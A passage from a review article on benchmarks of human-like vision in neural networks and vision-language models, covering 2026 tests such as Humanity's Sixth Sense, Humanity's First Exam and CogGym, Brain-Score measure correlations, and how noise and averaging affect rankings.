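If the added piece covers 200 pixels and the network's outline grows by 50, the change is 0.25. The researchers counted a piece as detected if the change was above 0.01, the threshold that best matched the human data. The networks, especially the smaller ones, also responded less to pieces in hollows. As networks grew larger or trained longer, their outlines became more exact and less like the human pattern.

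The threshold was the same for hollows and protrusions, so fitting it to human data can't by itself have created the difference between them. But neither people nor networks had to predict any motion, and the smaller networks may produce blurrier outlines, which would fill in hollows for reasons unrelated to physics. The study does show that a network can become less human-like by becoming more accurate, which an accuracy test would register only as an improvement.

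### Easy questions about everyday scenes

Two benchmarks from late 2026 test newer models on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about photographs and silent videos. The answers aren't directly visible and have to be inferred. One question asks whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars, and another asks why someone stops running after a bus. Reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer. A response is marked correct only if it meets every requirement on a checklist.

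In October 2026, people scored 93.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 percent. Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6 percent, so it could not have got most of its correct answers from the wording of the questions. Most models did worst on social understanding, such as working out what someone intends.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attribute 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to inferring what the picture doesn't show, and 5 percent to reasoning. These shares depend on how the categories are defined, because the most common single cause, missing a decisive visual cue (21 percent), was classed as a failure of inference. Classing it as perception would raise perception's share to about three-quarters. The researchers also did not repeat the questions with the visible facts written out, so the labels describe the mistakes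 in the answers but don't show which part of the model caused them.

Letting models use tools to inspect the images more closely provides better evidence. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent when it could take many steps with tools, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 41.2 to 57.7. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3. Across the four combinations of model and tools, errors about who or what was in the scene fell from 181 to 147. Errors in which a model mistook overlap in the flat picture for alignment in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101. So closer inspection can recover an overlooked detail, but it does not fix the trouble models have inferring depth.

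*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer even simpler questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 text and image questions in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variations. In November 2026, the best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variations. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest consistency score, 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

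Some of that drop would occur even if errors were random, because a model that misses 3 percent of questions will get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

These benchmarks measure accuracy, and *Humanity's First Exam* also measures consistency. Neither score shows whether a model gives the same wrong answers as people. The questions about emotions and intentions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* come closer to measuring agreement with people. Guo and colleagues say that scores on these questions reflect agreement with the people who wrote and checked the answers, not the truth about the people in the pictures.

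### Which failures models have overcome

Much of the accuracy gap appears to be closing. The table gives the October 2026 study's scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* for earlier and later models from the same companies.

| Company | Earlier model (%) | Later model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.0 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 46.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 23.5 | Claude Opus 5.5: 44.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 32.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 41.6 |
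| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2: 24.5 | Muse Spark 1.3: 37.4 |

Progress was uneven. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2 percent, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of OpenAI's improvement came with the next version.

The best models now rarely fail the simplest questions on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* originally included only questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had answered incorrectly at least once. By November, the best models answered nearly all of the exam correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because the five models also included the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which may have been the only one to fail some of the questions.

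Counting shows why it is risky to declare a whole ability solved. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues cite several studies in which newer models came closer to human performance at counting and at telling several objects apart. But counting was still the weakest ability on *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a test of visual perception. Accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 percent across the models, and their combined correct answers covered no more than about two-fifths of the counting questions. For a model, counting many objects in a difficult picture is evidently quite a different task from counting a few mugs.

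In the autumn of 2026, vision-language models were also still weak at judging depth, following events in video and answering consistently. VisFactor's scores are too old to show whether current models can copy a figure or mentally fold paper.

### Disagreement without wrong answers

A model that becomes more accurate will usually move closer to people on questions that people get right. Its accuracy is weak evidence of how closely it matches people on questions with no correct answer, such as who deserves the most blame for an accident. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in September, includes many questions of this kind. It converts 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format so that people and models get the same instructions, pictures and response options. The experiments use text, images and video. Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between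 April 2024 and April 2026.

The main score, R², is the squared correlation between the average human response and the model's average response across the items in an experiment. It measures whether the answers follow the same pattern, not whether they are equal. If people rate three drivers' blame at 20, 50 and 80 and a model rates it at 45, 50 and 55, R² is 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of responses, on a scale where 0 means an exact match.

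| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R²: best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R²: two halves of the human participants | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Difference in spread: best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Difference in spread: two halves of the human participants | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The human reference may be a little generous, because it splits people who took part in the same experiment. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, the new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² on these experiments was 0.62, so the gap is smaller with new participants but still there.

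Higher accuracy does not seem to explain why models differ from people, though only 11 of the experiments came with accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 percent, which is not a statistically significant difference. The better Gemini did relative to people on an experiment, the more closely its responses matched theirs (a correlation of 0.72), so some of the disagreement on these tasks would probably shrink as models improved.

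Agreement is improving too, but more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests. Among open models, larger ones agreed with people more in all three formats. By contrast, size did not reliably predict agreement for the outline networks of Gizdov and colleagues or for encoders on odd-one-out tasks. After accounting for size, a later release date was associated with better agreement on video but not on text or images.

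CogGym provides better evidence of misalignment than the accuracy tests do, but most of that misalignment can't be attributed to vision. The best R² was almost the same for text and images, and when a model reads a description of an accident and assigns blame differently from people, visual perception isn't involved. Vision may still add problems of its own, because the text and image experiments cover different questions. But given the similar scores, a low score on an image experiment isn't enough to show a visual cause.

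The case for a visual problem is stronger for physical reasoning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses matched people's least, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Similarity tests that use still images, such as THINGS and NIGHTS, don't require predicting what will happen next, so they could easily miss this disagreement. But VLMs also lack skill at physical reasoning, and Wu and colleagues note that these experiments tend to use more complex scenes than the others. A model that misjudges a ball's position will also mispredict where it lands, even if it reasons about motion exactly as people do.

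The accuracy tests mostly reveal a lack of skill that is shrinking, while CogGym reveals differences from human judgments that greater skill may only partly remove. Researchers could find out how many of those differences similarity tests miss by giving the same VLMs both CogGym and similarity tests, and by repeating the physics experiments with the objects' positions and speeds written out. If a model's answers still differed from people's when it was given those facts, the cause would lie in how it predicts events, which the distance between two still images cannot measure.

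## Whether the tests rank models alike

If the tests in the previous sections measured the same property, a model that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Researchers can check this by scoring many models on two tests and calculating a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other.

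Psychologists use the same reasoning to check questionnaires. A new measure of anxiety should agree with existing ones more than with a vocabulary test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks for language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They point out that two AI benchmarks may correlate weakly because one is a bad test, or because both are good tests of different things that share a loosely defined name. "Human-like vision" could be such a name. Noisy scores and a narrow range of models also lower correlations.

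### How noise and similar models lower a correlation

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, and their noise is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ r₂)

Suppose two tests measure the same property, so the true correlation is 1. The models' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and each test adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances are 16 and 4, so each test has a reliability of 16/20, or 0.8, and the observed correlation is also 0.8. In the table, the tests and their noise stay the same, but the models are more alike.

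| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability of each test | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Two tests of the same property can therefore correlate at only 0.2 if the models barely differ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate the highest possible correlation between noisy human ratings and noisy model predictions.

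Models often score nearly the same. On BAPPS, standard networks past the peak differ by about two points. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found several models effectively tied for first in predicting most regions of the human visual cortex. Fitting embeddings to human choices narrows the range of scores further, as it did for Avitan and Golan's 20 networks.

Noise can also raise a correlation if both tests share it. In an example from *Measured or Real?* (2026), the errors in two scores from the same training run correlated at 0.28. Two vision tests that use the same pictures and participants could share noise too.

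### Low agreement between measures on Brain-Score

Ahlert and colleagues took most of their data from Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how closely they match brains and behaviour. If their 69 measures all reflected one property and were equally reliable, an average correlation of 0.198 between them would imply a reliability of about 0.2, meaning that about four-fifths of the variance in the scores was noise.

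At least one of the behavioural measures is much more reliable than that. Klein and colleagues took the trials behind 52 models' error-consistency scores, resampled them 10,000 times and ranked the models each time. The new rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.88 with the original. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 94 percent of pairs kept their order. Klein and colleagues report 88 percent, which does not fit their definition of τ. The noise still matters a great deal among similar models, and any of Brain-Score's top ten models on error consistency could have been second best.

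The pattern of correlations also suggests that noise is not the only reason the tests disagree. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural measures correlated strongly with one another, especially those from the same dataset. Very noisy measures would not correlate this strongly unless they shared much of their noise. Correlations between behavioural and brain measures were low and sometimes negative, so a model that predicts brain recordings well does not necessarily make human-like mistakes.

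Ahlert and colleagues also added odd-one-out scores based on THINGS. These correlated most with scores for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, whose cells respond to simple features such as edges. One might have expected them to correlate more with other behavioural scores, or with scores for the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to whole objects.

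This result is surprising, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from only 42 models, all of them convolutional networks, and 25 are variants of just three designs. None is a transformer or a CLIP model. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and with so few models and such a strict threshold, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be significant. The narrow range of models probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement, since the average correlation was 0.21 in this group and 0.17 in a similar comparison of 80 models.

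### How averaging favours some measures

Brain-Score's overall score is the average of a model's brain score and its behaviour score, so whichever of the two varies more across models has more influence on the ranking.

Suppose brain scores run from 0.40 to 0.48 and behaviour scores from 0.20 to 0.60. Model A scores 0.48 on brain data and 0.45 on behaviour, while model B scores 0.42 and 0.58. B has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.465. But A's brain score is the best, and B's is near the bottom. If we rescale both ranges to run from 0 to 1, A averages 0.81 and B averages 0.60.

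In 2024, Brain-Score's overall score tracked behaviour scores more closely than brain scores. Ahlert and colleagues found that behaviour scores explained 95 percent of the variance in the overall score and brain scores explained 33 percent. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 percent. The two models ranked highest overall were 71st and 75th on brain data.

Averaging may be part of the reason, because measures that disagree partly cancel each other out. If four uncorrelated measures each have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard deviation of their average is 0.05. If the four were perfectly correlated, it would be 0.10. Behavioural measures agree with one another more than brain measures do, so averaging reduces their spread less.

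Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the scores. When they gave the brain and behaviour scores the same mean and standard deviation before averaging, the new ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original, but behaviour still dominated because a few models had extreme brain scores. When they instead averaged each model's ranks on the separate measures, the correlation was only 0.47. Neither method is clearly right, because ranks ignore how large the differences are and a standardised score changes whenever someone adds a model to the list.

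### Learning tasks compared with other tests

Demircan and colleagues compared how well encoders predicted people's choices in their two learning tasks with how the same encoders did on other tests.

| Other test | Correlation with the learning tasks |
|---|---|
| THINGS, after linear probing | 0.61 |
| THINGS, zero-shot | 0.54 |
| Similarity judgments from an independent dataset | 0.35 |
| NIGHTS | None found |
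| ClickMe (image regions that people use) | −0.48 |

The correlation is weaker when the tests have less in common. THINGS supplied both the photographs and the correct answers for the learning tasks, yet the correlation of 0.61 still leaves more than 60 percent of the variance in the rankings unexplained. The correlation of 0.35 is a better guide to how well a similarity test predicts performance on a learning task that uses different data.

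For ClickMe, people clicked on the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. Researchers compare maps of these clicks with maps of the pixels that most influence a model's answer. Independent noise can weaken a positive correlation but cannot make it reliably negative, so the correlation of −0.48 is hard to explain if both tests measure the same property. Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people on individual pixels may conflict with matching them on the meaning of whole images.

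The correlation could also depend on the choice of models. CLIP models did best on the learning tasks, so anything unusual about their pixel maps would lower the correlation. Ahlert and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with human attention maps and any other measure across their 42 convolutional networks.

### One training setting that affects six tests

Chang Ortega and colleagues provide evidence that the tests have something in common. They varied the balance between learning to classify images and learning what images look like. Each network outputs a number f(y) for every category y. The probability of category y is e^f(y) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all categories, and that sum indicates how probable the image is.

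Suppose a network gives a picture 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The exponentials are 7.4 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 88 percent. If another picture gets 5 and 3, the probability of "cat" is still 88 percent, but the total is 20 times as large, so the network treats the second picture as 20 times as probable. Training maximises

α c L_G + (1 − α) L_D

where L_D is the average log probability of the correct category, L_G is the average log probability of the images, and c keeps the two terms on a similar scale. At α = 0 the network only learns to classify, and at α = 1 it only learns what images look like. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions for each kind of training data, with α rising in steps of 0.1.

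Agreement with people peaked at an α of about 0.3 for ClickMe and 0.8 for CIFAR-10H, which measures how people's labels for small pictures are spread across categories. It peaked at about 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four tests: BAPPS, ratings of how glossy a surface looks, errors on distorted pictures, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

Holding the design constant also changed one earlier conclusion. Storrs and colleagues had found that a generative network predicted gloss ratings better than a classifier. In the new experiment, the pure classifier did better than the pure generative network, and an even mixture of the two beat both networks from the original study.

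All six peaks fall between the two extremes, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each peak had fallen at random on one of the 11 values, all six would have avoided the extremes about 30 percent of the time ((9/11)⁶ ≈ 0.30). The purely generative network was also bound to do badly on at least three tests, because they require it to name a category and its classifier was untrained. On the shape and texture pictures, preference for shape rose steadily with α instead of peaking in the middle. Four of the six peaks lie close together, which is more convincing.

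The result is compatible with low correlations between test scores across unrelated models. One training setting can improve a given network on several tests, even when networks with different designs, sizes and training data rank differently on each.

The two tests would not always rank even these networks alike. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.8 moves a network away from the best value for ClickMe and towards the best value for CIFAR-10H. If scores change steadily between the two peaks, the tests would be negatively correlated across networks in that range. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human alignment is "not a single scalar property".

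### Rankings that change with difficulty

Models can also change places within one test as its images get harder. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, re-analysed human responses to pictures with blur, noise, low contrast and other distortions. Settings such as the width of a blur and the amount of noise have no common scale, so they measured difficulty by its effect on people:

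Δ = (l_distorted − l_undistorted) / s

Here l is the average over participants of ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is a participant's accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of these values for undistorted pictures. For undistorted pictures, l is 2.14, which corresponds to about 89 percent accuracy, and s is 0.28. A distortion that lowers everyone's accuracy to 75 percent gives l = 1.10 and Δ = −3.7.

Xu and colleagues sorted the distortions into four groups by difficulty and left out the hardest group, where people were only guessing. They scored 31 models on whether each model failed on the same pictures as people and gave the same wrong answers, relative to how well people matched one another.

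| Kind of model | Moderate distortion | Severe distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Close to people | Least like people |
| Vision transformers | Least like people | Close to people |
| CLIP and BLIP (trained on images with captions) | Close to people | Close to people |

No model came near the agreement between people, so models are "close" to humans only relative to other models. Two researchers could run the same kind of test and disagree about whether convolutional networks or transformers are more human-like, just because one used stronger distortions. A benchmark that averages over all distortions would hide this reversal, and its ranking would depend on how many severe distortions it included.

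Only four people saw each distortion, and the kinds of model differ in training data as well as design, so the cause of the reversal is uncertain. The reversal does show that a low correlation between two tests need not mean that they probe different levels of representation, since one test may be harder than the other.

### What each test measures

The type of response can also affect how models rank. Desai and colleagues found that two language benchmarks rank models more alike when they share a concept, such as reasoning, or a scoring format, such as multiple choice. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

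The same could be true of vision tests. In the table, many of the low-level and semantic tests score similarity judgments, while most of the mid-level and cognitive ones score right answers or shared errors. A low correlation between THINGS and VisFactor, for example, could come from their different levels, their different response types, or both.

| Test | Level | Response scored | Human reference | What a high score leaves open |
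|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAPPS | Low | Closer of two distorted patches | Two raters agree about 67% of the time | Contrast sensitivity; similarity of whole scenes |
| TID2013 | Low | Order of damaged photographs by distance from the original | Average ratings | Comparisons between different scenes |
| Contrast tests | Low | Distances between simple patterns | Measured thresholds and matches | Everything beyond simple patterns |
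| Gloss | Mid | Predicted glossiness | Average ratings from 20 people | Perception of other materials |
| NIGHTS | Low to mid | Closer of two whole images | Unanimous votes | Whether colour, pose or number decided the choice |
| Rated photograph pairs | Mixed | Similarity of each pair | Scores from people's picks | Whether response times also match |
| Named-aspect similarity | Mixed | Odd one out in a stated aspect | Consensus of 67.5%, or at most 59.4% without self-agreement | Whether the model fully separates the aspects |
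| THINGS | Semantic | Odd one out of three objects | Ceiling of 67–68% | Fine distinctions; reasons for each choice |
| Levels | Semantic | Odd one out, from broad to narrow | One person matches the majority 62–89% of the time | Effects of context |
| CIFAR-10H | Semantic | Spread of category answers | About 51 labels per picture | Which features make a picture ambiguous |
| ClickMe | Mid to semantic | Influential image regions | Agreement between people's maps | What the model does with those regions |
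| Distorted pictures | Low to semantic | Shared errors | Error consistency of about 0.4 between people | Which features cause the errors |
| Shape against texture | Mid | Share of answers that follow shape | About 96% | Agreement on individual pictures |
| Category and reward learning | Cognitive | Choices during learning | People's choices, with no ceiling | Rules unrelated to similarity data |
| Unfamiliar objects | Cognitive | Accuracy as learning proceeds | Human learning curves | Whether learner or encoder produced the match |
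| Visual working memory | Cognitive | Which trials are difficult | Correlation of 0.787 between two groups | Whether the model remembers as people do |
| MOCHI | Mid | Same object from another viewpoint | 0.78, where guessing is 0 | Detecting that no views match |
| 3D-PC | Mid to cognitive | Depth order and visibility | 74.7% and 86.8% | Whether the model follows lines of sight |
| Fragmented outlines | Mid | Object names | Accuracy of 50 people | Whether errors match |
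| Silhouettes | Mid | Object names and shared errors | Error consistency of 0.489 between people | Whether the model completes gaps |
| Coloured marks and series | Mid | Odd colour out; number of colours | Colour judgments; limit of 6–12 colours | Whether counting fails where people's does |
| Scrambled layouts | Mid | Most different of three images | Accuracy of 32 people | Use of traces left by image synthesis |
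| VisFactor | Cognitive | Right answers | Students average 78.8% | Whether the same items are hard |
| Block towers | Cognitive | Right answers and rewards | Average accuracy on 100 photographs | Whether models and people misjudge the same towers |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Cognitive | Right answers | 93.1% | Whether wrong answers match |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Mid to cognitive | Right answers, repeated | Questions that people find easy | Whether wrong answers match |
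| CogGym | Cognitive | Pattern of average responses | R² of 0.92–0.95 between two halves | Whether vision or general knowledge produced the match |

Psychologists separate the effects of concept and format by measuring every concept with every method. For vision, that would mean testing the same models on both similarity judgments and questions with right answers at all four levels, using images of matched difficulty. The nearest existing comparison is between THINGS and MOCHI, which use the same kind of triplet. In Athreya and Malladi's results, CLIP agreed with people more often than DINOv2 on THINGS objects, but on MOCHI, DINOv2 beat CLIP at every size. The number of images can't explain the reversal because it is the same in both tests. The reversal might occur because MOCHI requires recognising shape from a new viewpoint, or because MOCHI has correct answers and THINGS does not.
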